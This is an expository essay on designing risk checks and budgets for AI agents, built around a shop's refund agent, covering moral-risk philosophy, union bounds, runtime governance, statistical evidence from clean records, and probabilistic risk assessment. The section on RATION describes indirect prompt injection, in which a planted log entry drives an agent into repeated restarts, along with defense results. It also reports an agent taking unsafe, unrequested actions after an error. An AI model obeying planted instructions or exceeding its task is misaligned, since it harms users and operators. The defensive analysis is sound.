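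Accumulation is different from interaction. Huemer gives the example of a bomb technician who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will set it off by cutting both. The software equivalent is an agent that asks to delete both copies of a file. If the check tests both requests at the same time, it finds another copy each time and approves both. The shop can fix this by handling the requests one at a time, since the second would then fail the check. That wouldn't help with the skiers, because neither shot affects the other and the risks add up.

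### Protecting each person separately

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, replied that the paradox disappears if the rule exists to protect individuals, because the rule then depends on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to their own risk of wrongful death but not to the other skier's. Each skier's risk is 9%, so the theory permits shooting both, whether with one bullet or two.

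Huemer points out that the paradox returns when several risks fall on the same person. The reply also ranks some options absurdly. Suppose the limit is 10% per person and a soldier can end a war, saving many more lives than it costs, in any of three ways:

1. Shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
2. Bomb a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent and a 90% chance of all being enemy fighters.
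3. Have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

Only the first option puts anyone above the limit, so the rule forbids it. The rule permits destroying a city because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

Under this reply, an approval check would have to keep a running total of the risk to each customer. If every message the agent sends has a 0.1% chance of exposing private information, a customer who receives 50 messages faces a risk of almost 5%. Checking each message separately would miss this, so even the individualist rule requires a record of earlier messages. The reply doesn't work for the shop's own money, because every mistaken refund harms the same party. Huemer's point about repeated risks to one person therefore applies to every refund the shop pays.

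### Judging each choice on its own

*Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) defends thresholds with a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails, another pays $1 if it lands heads, and each pays nothing otherwise. The first ticket dominates the second because both have the same chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

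Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. The outcomes, from best to worst, are keeping a real promise, enjoying the game with no promise broken, painting when there was no promise, and breaking a promise. Let p be the probability that there was a promise. Painting has probability p of turning out at least as well as enjoying the game with no promise broken, since that happens only if the promise was real. Going to the game has probability 1 − p of turning out at least that well. For each of the other outcomes, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to lead to a result that good or better. Painting therefore dominates if p is at least 0.5.

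This gives a threshold without requiring anyone to quantify how bad a broken promise is. But Tarsney recognizes that 50% is far too lax for serious harms, because it would not stop a judge from punishing a defendant with a 49% chance of being innocent. He presents the threshold as a minimum that other principles could tighten.

Tarsney denies that the combined risk of a series of choices matters morally. The rule applies to each choice separately, and the verdict on the series follows from those verdicts. If a person can shoot each skier separately, shooting both with one bullet counts as two choices, and both may be permissible. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, shooting both is a single choice, and the theory forbids it. Tarsney admits that this difference is extremely counterintuitive.

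Tarsney accepts that an absolute rule may permit many risks taken separately but forbid the same risks taken in a single choice, because the alternatives look worse. Suppose someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. It seems they may do this 1,000 times in a lifetime, with different people each time, though they would then be about 99.996% likely to kill at least one innocent person. If so, it is hard to see why they couldn't take all 1,000 risks at once, or by pressing a single button. Further small steps lead to killing ten known innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which an absolute rule can't allow. Tarsney thinks the least implausible step to reject is the one from many separate choices to a single choice.

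This is the closest thing to a philosophical defense of a check that evaluates one action at a time. It relies on a special feature of absolute moral rules, which is that a person may not break one now even to avoid breaking it five times later. But a shop would usually make one mistaken refund to prevent five, so it has no reason to ignore the total.

### Why a rule about single acts runs into trouble

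Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the problem affects more than simple probability thresholds. The result covers any absolute rule that judges an act by its own prospect alone, meaning its possible outcomes and their probabilities, without looking at the alternatives. Proposition 1 states that no such rule can meet four requirements:

1. It gives every act a verdict, either permissible or impermissible.
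2. It forbids some acts that are not certain to violate a constraint.
3. It permits some acts that might violate one.
4. It gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations.

Under the second and third requirements, the rule must draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The line could be based on probability, expected harm, or how widely the outcomes vary. If every act in a series falls on the permissible side, the fourth requirement makes the whole series permissible too, because describing the acts as one course of action doesn't change them. But with enough acts, the series is as risky as something on the forbidden side. The rule then both permits and forbids the same series, which violates the first requirement.

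The proof also assumes that how much one feature of an act counts morally doesn't depend on its other features. Lee-Stronach leaves this fifth assumption out of the main statement for simplicity. Someone could avoid the proof's conclusion by rejecting this assumption, by insisting that one level of description is the correct one, as Tarsney roughly does, or by letting the line move with the context. Lee-Stronach warns that all these responses may look ad hoc.

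A rule that compares alternatives has no fixed threshold for many small risks to exceed together, because it considers only whether another available option would be better. Lee-Stronach gives two examples of such rules that meet all four requirements and still never permit a known violation for the sake of a benefit. The "lexicographic" rule chooses the option that best avoids wrongs and considers benefits only to break ties. The other rule caps the total value of benefits so that they can never outweigh a known violation, as the shop did with its $5,000 cap.

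The lexicographic rule, like an infinite loss, would block every refund if paying twice were the only wrong it covered. A cap on total benefit is more practical, but the check would need information about the agent's other actions, because each extra benefit counts for less as the total approaches the cap.

Ordinary expected loss has no cap, so it is easy to add up over many actions. Paying the original headphones claim had an expected loss of $4.80, against about $24 for refusing it. For 1,000 similar claims, the figures are $4,800 and about $24,000, so the shop should pay whether it considers the claims singly or as a batch. Correlation between claims doesn't change these totals, but it matters if the shop could go bankrupt. However, Lee-Stronach proves that if benefits add up without limit, they will eventually outweigh any violation under a rule that maximizes expected value.

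A similar puzzle, the lottery paradox, concerns belief. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. If a 99% chance is enough to accept a claim, a person should accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. But together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows is false. In the same way, a shop can have good reason to believe that each of 1,000 approvals was correct and equally good reason to expect that one of them was wrong, so an auditor who confirms that every approval was justified hasn't ruled out mistakes.

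### Dividing a risk budget

Engineers usually start from the total. They set a risk budget, which limits the probability of harm over a whole series of actions, and divide it among them. The division relies on the union bound:

P(at least one harm) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If the shop accepts a 5% chance of serious harm over 1,000 actions, it can allow each action a chance of 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. This limit keeps the total risk within 5% however the failures are related. If they are independent, the shop could allow 0.0000513 instead, so the limit is only slightly stricter than necessary. If they all share one cause, the limit is much stricter than necessary, because each action could have a 5% chance of harm without the total exceeding 5%.

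The shares need not be equal. The shop could allow a risk of 0.00002 for each of 990 routine refunds and 0.003 for each of ten important actions, for a total of just under 5%. Unequal shares make sense when the risk of some actions would be expensive to reduce.

People who plan routes for robots often write the limit for the whole plan as a joint chance constraint:

P(every condition holds at every step) ≥ 1 − Δ,

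where Δ is the budget. An individual chance constraint covers one condition at one step. A 1,000-step plan could satisfy an individual limit of 99.9% at every step and still have only a 37% chance of getting through without a violation, if the failures are independent. The planner looks for the most useful plan that meets the joint constraint. Calculating the joint probability exactly requires knowing how the failures are related, so planners often use the union bound as a safe substitute.

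A budget limits harm only over the period it covers. If a shop allows itself a 5% risk each month, and the months are independent, its risk over a year is 46%. Each action's share of the budget can also be too small to verify, since showing that an action has a risk below 0.00005 takes far more evidence than a short record without accidents.

Philosophers object that a risk budget makes the right decision depend on irrelevant history. Huemer imagines a limit on each juror's total risk of punishing the innocent. One jury might need to be only 95% sure of a defendant's guilt, while another would need to be 99% sure because it had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the second has used more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

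The objection is partly valid in the shop example. An honest customer shouldn't lose a refund because the agent took too many risks earlier in the month. Dividing the risk budget in advance avoids this, since similar claims get the same share no matter when they arrive.

An exhausted risk budget can also be the wrong reason to refuse an action. Suppose the shop sets a monthly limit of $5,000 on expected losses from refunds. Claims like the original headphones claim would exhaust it after 1,041 payments, but refusing the next one would still cost the shop more than paying it. For ordinary losses like these, an exhausted budget is a better reason to investigate than to stop. A hard stop makes more sense when the harm would be disastrous and delay would cause few problems.

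### Conditions on a whole sequence

Actions that are harmless alone can be harmful in combination. An agent does nothing wrong by reading a confidential database or by emailing an outsider, but one that does both may have leaked the data. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose testing each action against the "path", meaning everything the agent has done so far on the task.

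Each of their policies takes four inputs: the agent's identity, its path, the action it proposes and a shared record of what other agents in the organization have done. The policy returns a number from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability that the action would violate the policy. One example blocks a high-risk agent from any external action unless a person's approval appears earlier in the path. Another is for a bank whose advisory and trading staff must not share certain information. If an agent has seen data from one side, the policy blocks it from dealing with the other. This policy needs the shared record because each agent's path might look innocent on its own.

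A Boolean check can do most of this. Kaptein and colleagues expect the large majority of useful policies to be yes-or-no checks on the path, such as whether an approval has occurred. The software can store a few facts, such as the number of steps and the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, and update them as it goes instead of rereading the whole history each time. *SARC* (2026), a similar framework, could use the same policies and adds a queue for human review that accounts for how long an action remains reversible.

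For policies that return probabilities, the software combines the results into one score for the proposed action:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ),

where πⱼ is the result from policy j. This is the chance of violating at least one policy if the violations are independent. If ten policies each return 0.05, the score is 0.40, which could block an action that no single policy would stop. But if all ten are reacting to the same fact, the true chance may be only 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that adding policies can push the score up in this way, and they recommend running new policies without enforcement first.

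They then set a budget for all the organization's agents. The aim is to do as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of tasks that end in a violation at or below a limit B. The basic version counts a trivial violation the same as a disastrous one, though they note that it would be easy to weight violations by severity.

The total counts only the score at the last step of each task, so it can miss risk from earlier steps. Under the example policy for data leaks, a step that sends nothing outside the organization scores 0. If an agent sends sensitive data out at a score of 0.3 and then finishes by saving a note, the task adds nothing to the total. Adding the scores of every step that went ahead would avoid this. By the union bound, that sum would never be lower than the true risk, provided each score was an accurate probability.

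Estimating the probabilities accurately is the hard part. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and software from their company, Kyvvu, treats the scores as signs of severity because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. They call this the central open problem. If a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance, a budget of 0.1 expected violations doesn't reliably keep the expected number to 0.1. They also leave open which tasks to stop when the budget runs out.

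### Running totals in RATION

A simpler approach is to count things that software can measure directly. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built mainly to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. In one example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for every restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

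Before a task begins, a language model extracts any explicit limits from the user's request. These can restrict a value ("send this to Alice"), the size of one action (at most $200 per transfer) or a total (at most three emails). The model also assigns the task to a category. Each category has a list of allowed tools and three behavioral thresholds, for the number of tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past tasks in the category.

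Software that doesn't use a language model then checks every call and keeps each total separately. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed a behavioral threshold, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reread the user's request and consider whether the call is necessary. The threshold then rises to 1.5 times its previous value, and the agent may propose the call again.

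Unlike a risk budget, which can run out, the behavioral thresholds therefore slow an agent down without capping what it does. Suppose the threshold for calls that change data starts at 10 and rises by half after each intervention, to 15, then 22.5, and so on. An agent that insists each time can make 100 such calls after only six interventions.

This leniency makes sense because blocking every task that exceeds a threshold would refuse many legitimate ones. By definition, about 5% of past tasks exceeded each threshold, and those tasks were legitimate. With three thresholds, the union bound implies that up to 15% of similar tasks would trigger at least one interruption. In products where a user is present, Du and colleagues suggest asking the user whether to continue.

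They tested RATION on four benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 for DTap and GPT-4.1 for the rest. In each pair of figures, the first is for the agent with no defense and the second is for the agent with RATION:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed during an attack | User's task completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
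| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Some of the 13 other defenses stopped more attacks on DTap or AgentDyn, but they did so by preventing much of the agent's useful work. A filter that restricted the agent's tools cut the success rate of attacks on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks while under attack.

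These figures alone don't show that running totals were responsible, since RATION also applies rules to single actions. Du and colleagues separated the effects by adding one kind of rule at a time:

| Rules in force | Successful attacks, DTap (telecom tasks) | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also explicit totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
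| Also the list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also behavioral thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Limits on single actions, which work like an ordinary Boolean check, produced most of the gain on both benchmarks. Explicit totals and behavioral thresholds accounted for about 18 of the 52 percentage points gained on AgentDyn, but fewer than 3 of the 36 on the telecom tasks. Adding the rules in another order might have changed this split. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed during an attack also fell from 63.6% to 57.3% when the behavioral thresholds were added.

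Setting the thresholds at the 80th percentile, the 95th or the highest value in past tasks changed the rate of successful attacks by less than half a percentage point on both benchmarks. This is convenient for users, but it also suggests that the totals act mostly as a prompt to think again.

RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, an agent asked for a web page that didn't exist, and the error led it to take unsafe actions, such as trying addresses the user hadn't requested. The agent took unsafe actions in 83.3% of runs with no defense, 25.0% with the best of the six other defenses tested, and none with RATION.

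RATION's counts don't measure probability or loss. Ten calls that each add a harmless note count the same towards the behavioral threshold as ten that each delete a customer's account. Du and colleagues say that particular industries will need their own measures. A shop could instead add up the expected loss of each call, if it could estimate those losses.

The totals also cover only one task at a time. If a bug makes the shop's agent send one unnecessary refund in each of 1,000 tasks, every task can stay within its limits. Catching the bug would require adding up refunds across tasks, for example with the shared record that Kaptein and colleagues propose.

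## What a record without violations shows

The absence of violations can be a reason to allow a single action, as when a shop pays a refund because it breaks none of the shop's rules. People also use it as evidence that a whole system is safe, for example because an agent has paid 1,000 refunds without a violation. This second use requires statistics and the right record.

A Boolean check approves an action only if it finds no violation, so its log of approved refunds will show no violations even if the conditions are badly chosen or the ledger is full of errors. To find out whether the refunds should have been approved, the shop has to examine them in some other way. For example, an employee could compare a random sample with bank statements and returned goods.

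### How much 1,000 clean refunds prove

Suppose the employee examines 1,000 refunds and finds that the shop was right to pay all of them. Let p be the probability that any one refund is wrong, and suppose the refunds are independent. The chance that n refunds are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

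For 1,000 refunds, the bound is 0.299%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would be clean.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. Taking logarithms of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
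| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

The bound never reaches zero. If the shop pays 100,000 refunds a year, its clean sample of 1,000 is still compatible with about 300 wrong payments a year. Whether the shop can tolerate that depends on how much each one costs, which a count of violations doesn't measure.

The 95% describes how hard the test would have been for a bad system to pass, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is not the probability that this agent's true rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test.

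The calculation assumes that the employee spots every wrong refund. If the audit catches only half of them, at random, the rate of caught errors is half the true rate. The clean sample limits the rate of caught errors to 0.299%, so it limits the true rate only to 0.598%. If the audit catches a share s of the errors, the bound is roughly 3/(sn), so an audit that catches one error in ten gives a bound of 3%. The sample gives no bound on the rate of errors that the audit can't detect, such as convincing false claims.

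A clean record provides no information about s, because an audit that missed every violation would also produce one. The shop could estimate s by planting refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many the employee finds. Zabolotnii's blind cases served the same purpose for the file-change detectors, which missed about a quarter of the faults they were meant to catch.

Refused actions are harder to judge than allowed ones. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's next move or intervenes. If it allows the move, the outcome usually shows whether that was right. If it makes the car brake and nothing goes wrong, the braking may have been unnecessary, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it. The shop has the same problem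 with refused refunds, since it rarely finds out which customers were honest.

The log must also record what kind of mistake occurred. In Salako and Muhammad's illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would be the same if all four had been missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

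### When the sample doesn't match the future

The bound applies to future refunds only if they resemble the sample. It also assumes that refunds succeed or fail independently. If the agent handled the 1,000 refunds in ten batches of 100, and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, the shop has only ten independent trials. The bound is then 25.9% of batches instead of 0.3% of refunds.

Results from one version of the software may not predict how the next will behave, because an update may introduce a new fault. Repeated testing can also mislead. Suppose the agent gets 0.299% of refunds wrong. After each failed audit, the shop applies a patch that makes no difference and audits another 1,000 refunds. Each audit has a 5% chance of being clean, so the shop has a better than even chance of a clean result within 14 audits. If it reports only the last audit, the agent will look better than it is.

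The customers can also change. An audit in March may be poor evidence about December, when more people buy from the shop for the first time and more thieves may try stolen accounts.

Easy test cases can hide a fault indefinitely. Suppose 10% of real requests involve orders with several items, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong but everything else right. Its true error rate is 1%. If the test contains only single-item orders, the agent will pass no matter how many the shop tries. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same complaint about self-driving cars that collect "low value" miles on empty roads.

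Random samples are a particularly poor guide when somebody is looking for the fault. If an odd phrasing causes the agent to wrongly pay one request in 100,000, the agent has a 99% chance of handling 1,000 random requests without an error. But a thief who discovers the phrasing can use it every time. Thieves can also avoid the audit. If they learn that the employee checks only refunds above $50, they can keep claiming $49, and the record will show no violations despite the growing losses.

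### Thirty billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a similar calculation to argue that test driving alone can't establish that a self-driving car is safe, which is partly why they proposed the RSS distance rule. Their Lemma 1 shows that if an event has probability p below 0.1, a tester who runs 1/p independent trials has at least an e⁻² chance, or about 13.5%, of never seeing it.

The proof first needs the fact that 1 − x ≥ e^(−2x) when x is between 0 and 0.1. Both sides equal 1 when x is 0. The difference between them, 1 − x − e^(−2x), has a slope of 2e^(−2x) − 1, which is positive for all x up to 0.34. The difference therefore starts at zero and rises, so it can't be negative anywhere in the range. Putting p in place of x gives

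(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ (e^(−2p))^(1/p) = e⁻².

The true chance is higher, about 35% when p is 0.1 and approaching 37% as p gets smaller. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials therefore has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If it does, its record is the same as that of a system that never fails.

They then apply this to fatal accidents, with the same target of one per billion hours of driving. Showing that the target is met would take at least a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 mph.

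By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is at most one per billion hours requires three billion hours without a death, or about 90 billion miles. Even 30 billion miles is therefore too few. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the company has to start again if it changes one line of the car's planning software, because the change may have introduced a new way to fail.

They argue that simulating so many miles shifts the problem to showing that the simulator is accurate. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly. The company then writes a new program that, very rarely, does something strange that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model how people react to this, because the old program never did it. Its accuracy with the old program is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate with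 the new one.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. This figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by the human death rate of 0.0000000109 per mile is about 275 million. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles.

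According to GlobalSpec, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to cover the required distance, so test driving could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

The mileage has since grown about 200-fold. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

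| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

These figures are much stronger evidence than a clean record would be. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Injuries, unlike deaths, are common enough to give a useful comparison within a few hundred million miles. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries.

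The claim that deaths have fallen as much as injuries needs its own evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise this objection to counting "disengagements", when a human takes over from the software. Disengagements are frequent, so data accumulates quickly, but near-accidents may not predict accidents in the rare and difficult cases that kill people.

The comparison with human drivers is also imperfect. Many people don't report their crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for all injuries. It adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive but not for the time of day. The human figures leave out freeways and include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's cities have little snow. Because Waymo approves each software release separately, the total presumably combines the records of many versions.

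An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller but still large difference over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026), compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and only 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

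The same study shows why a record of failures also needs a measure of total activity. Driverless-car companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, which only Waymo reports voluntarily. The researchers found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate for either. Similarly, a shop that knew it had paid ten wrong refunds, but not how many refunds it had paid in total, could not calculate its error rate.

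Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable, to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It doesn't treat its record as proof that they are.

### A pass mark for the failure rate

However long the record is, somebody has to decide what failure rate is low enough. Levy and Perl propose a certification scheme in which a public authority sets this limit, called δ, and the range of inputs it covers, called ε. For a camera, ε might include a certain amount of glare or a scratched lens. The developer can't choose either one after seeing the results.

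The statistical test then needs only the system's outputs, not its internal workings. For a camera system that recognizes pedestrians, it goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a photograph that the system classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies, all within ε.
2. For each copy, record the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidence figures follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and mathematically transform them if they don't.
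4. Use the curve to calculate how often a random alteration would push a wrong answer over a set confidence threshold.
5. Repeat this for a random selection of photographs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if and only if the resulting upper bound is at most δ. The developer has to rerun the test after any significant update.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with automatic emergency braking. They set δ at one failure per billion hours of operation and divide it among glare, lens damage and electronic noise, according to how often the car will meet each. This works like the risk budgets described earlier. The case study is a proof of concept that shows how a developer would apply the test, but it gives no measured failure rate for a real braking system.

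The estimate is valid only if the distribution stays normal well beyond the range of the data. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, but a sample of 1,000 altered photographs will seldom include anything beyond four. A test of normality on that sample can't confirm that the distribution is still normal at six.

Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of the exact answer on small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. With typing errors in text, the confidence figures often failed the normality test, and without normality the formal guarantee doesn't hold. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% against a true 94.61% in one case. That error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. This accuracy would be good enough for many purposes, but it doesn't show that the method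 can measure the very low failure rates that the braking example needs.

The margin for sampling error, which Levy and Perl calculate with Hoeffding's inequality, is another obstacle. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). A margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence therefore requires n = ln(100) / (2t²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. The zero-failure bound would need only about 4.6 billion clean trials for the same claim. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and could lead to the rejection of systems that are safe enough. At this target, no system could pass, since nobody could test 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs.

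The certificate covers random variation within ε but not deliberate attacks or unfamiliar conditions, so Levy and Perl want a separate monitor to switch the car to a safe fallback when conditions move outside the certified range. If the authority chooses ε badly, a system can pass the test and still be dangerous on the road.

A certificate of this kind is a pass-or-fail judgment about a probability. Its only condition is that the upper bound is no higher than δ, and testing this requires an estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the shop's agent may be used only if it gets at most 0.5% of refunds wrong. With a perfect audit, the 1,000 clean refunds give a bound of 0.299%, and the agent passes. If the audit catches only half of the errors, the same record gives a bound of 0.598%, and the agent fails. A limit of 0.5% might also be reasonable for $120 refunds but far too high for an agent that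 deletes customers' accounts.

### Using what was known before the test

A test without failures should give more confidence in a system that was carefully checked beforehand than in one that was not. Bayesian statistics accounts for this by starting from a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when the test has produced no failures, the answer depends heavily on the parts of the prior they made up.

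Conservative Bayesian inference, as used by Zhao and colleagues, requires the assessor to state only a goal g for the failure rate and a probability θ that the system already meets it. One way to estimate θ is to take the share of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that later proved to meet the goal. Of all the priors that fit this statement and a lower limit on the possible failure rate, the method then uses the one that leads to the least confidence.

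Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most b, where b is higher than g. After n trials without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

In this worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses the goal is barely worse than b, so it has the highest possible chance of passing the test by luck.

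Suppose the shop's goal is one wrong refund in 10,000 and it wants to claim an error rate of at most 0.3%. If thorough checks of the code and the ledger make the shop 80% confident that the agent meets the goal, 1,000 clean refunds raise its confidence in the claim to 98.6%. If the shop starts out 10% confident that the agent meets the goal, the same 1,000 refunds raise its confidence in the claim to 67%.

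The method changes Kalra and Paddock's estimate just as much. An assessor who is already 90% confident that self-driving cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to claim with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The method also limits what can be claimed, since no number of miles without a death can support a death rate lower than the goal.

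To claim a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the same confident assessor would need about 186 million miles without a death, according to the formula. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a single death would raise this to 3.9 billion miles.

The method also offers an alternative to starting again after every software change. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough for the confident assessor. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because a one-in-five chance that the update made things worse removes most of the advantage of having strong evidence about the old design before it went on the road.

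## Estimating the risk, and where the estimate fails

A new agent has no record, so the shop cannot estimate future losses by counting past ones. In PRA, the analyst instead breaks a rare loss into more common steps, estimates the probability of each and combines the results.

*An Overview of Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Safety* (2024) describes the standard procedure that nuclear engineers follow. They choose an event that could start an accident, work out what could happen next, estimate how reliably each safeguard would respond, and compare the resulting risk with a safety goal. If the risk is too high, they change the design or the operating procedures and repeat the analysis. They can use an existing plant's own failure data, but for a new design they have to use data from other plants, which may not apply.

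### A small risk assessment of the refund agent

Suppose the shop also sells to businesses, and each wrong refund on a business order costs it $50,000. The agent requests ten of these wrong refunds a year, mostly on orders the shop has already refunded. An automated check misses 10% of these wrong refunds. An employee reviews every request that passes the check and misses 20% of the wrong ones.

An event tree starts from the wrong request and branches at each safeguard:

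| What happens | Calculation | Times a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check stops the request | 10 × 0.90 | 9 | $0 |
| The check misses it and the reviewer stops it | 10 × 0.10 × 0.80 | 0.8 | $0 |
| Both miss it | 10 × 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.2 | $10,000 |

The shop should expect one loss every five years, or $10,000 a year on average.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, which it connects with "and" and "or". The check misses a wrong request if the ledger doesn't show the earlier refund *or* no condition covers the mistake. The ledger doesn't show the refund if the payment service was late in reporting it *and* nobody has compared the ledger with the bank account since. If these two events are independent and have probabilities of 25% and 30%, the refund is missing from the ledger for 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of wrong requests. If missing conditions account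 for another 2.5%, the two causes together make up the 10% of wrong requests that the check misses.

All these inputs are uncertain. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each of the three main ones (the number of wrong requests and the two miss rates) lies between half and double its stated value. The expected loss would be $1,250 a year if all three were at the low end and $80,000 if all three were at the high end. Both extremes are unlikely because errors in separate inputs tend to cancel. Analysts therefore usually have a computer draw each input at random thousands of times, then examine the spread of the results. If the inputs follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the annual loss is about $3,000 to $33,000.

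NASA did the same on a much larger scale for the Space Shuttle. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others contributed to the model that Hamlin, Canga and colleagues describe in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. The model estimated the average risk of losing the crew and vehicle at 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. The most likely scenario for such a loss was a strike in orbit by a small meteoroid or a piece of space debris, at 1 in 277. The ten most likely scenarios made up about 74% of the total risk.

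### One mistake that gets past both safeguards

Multiplying 10% by 20% assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching mistakes that fooled the check as at catching any others. Suppose the shop measured the 20% by planting wrong requests while the ledger was accurate. In daily work, the reviewer uses the same ledger as the check. If an earlier refund is missing from it, the reviewer sees nothing wrong either.

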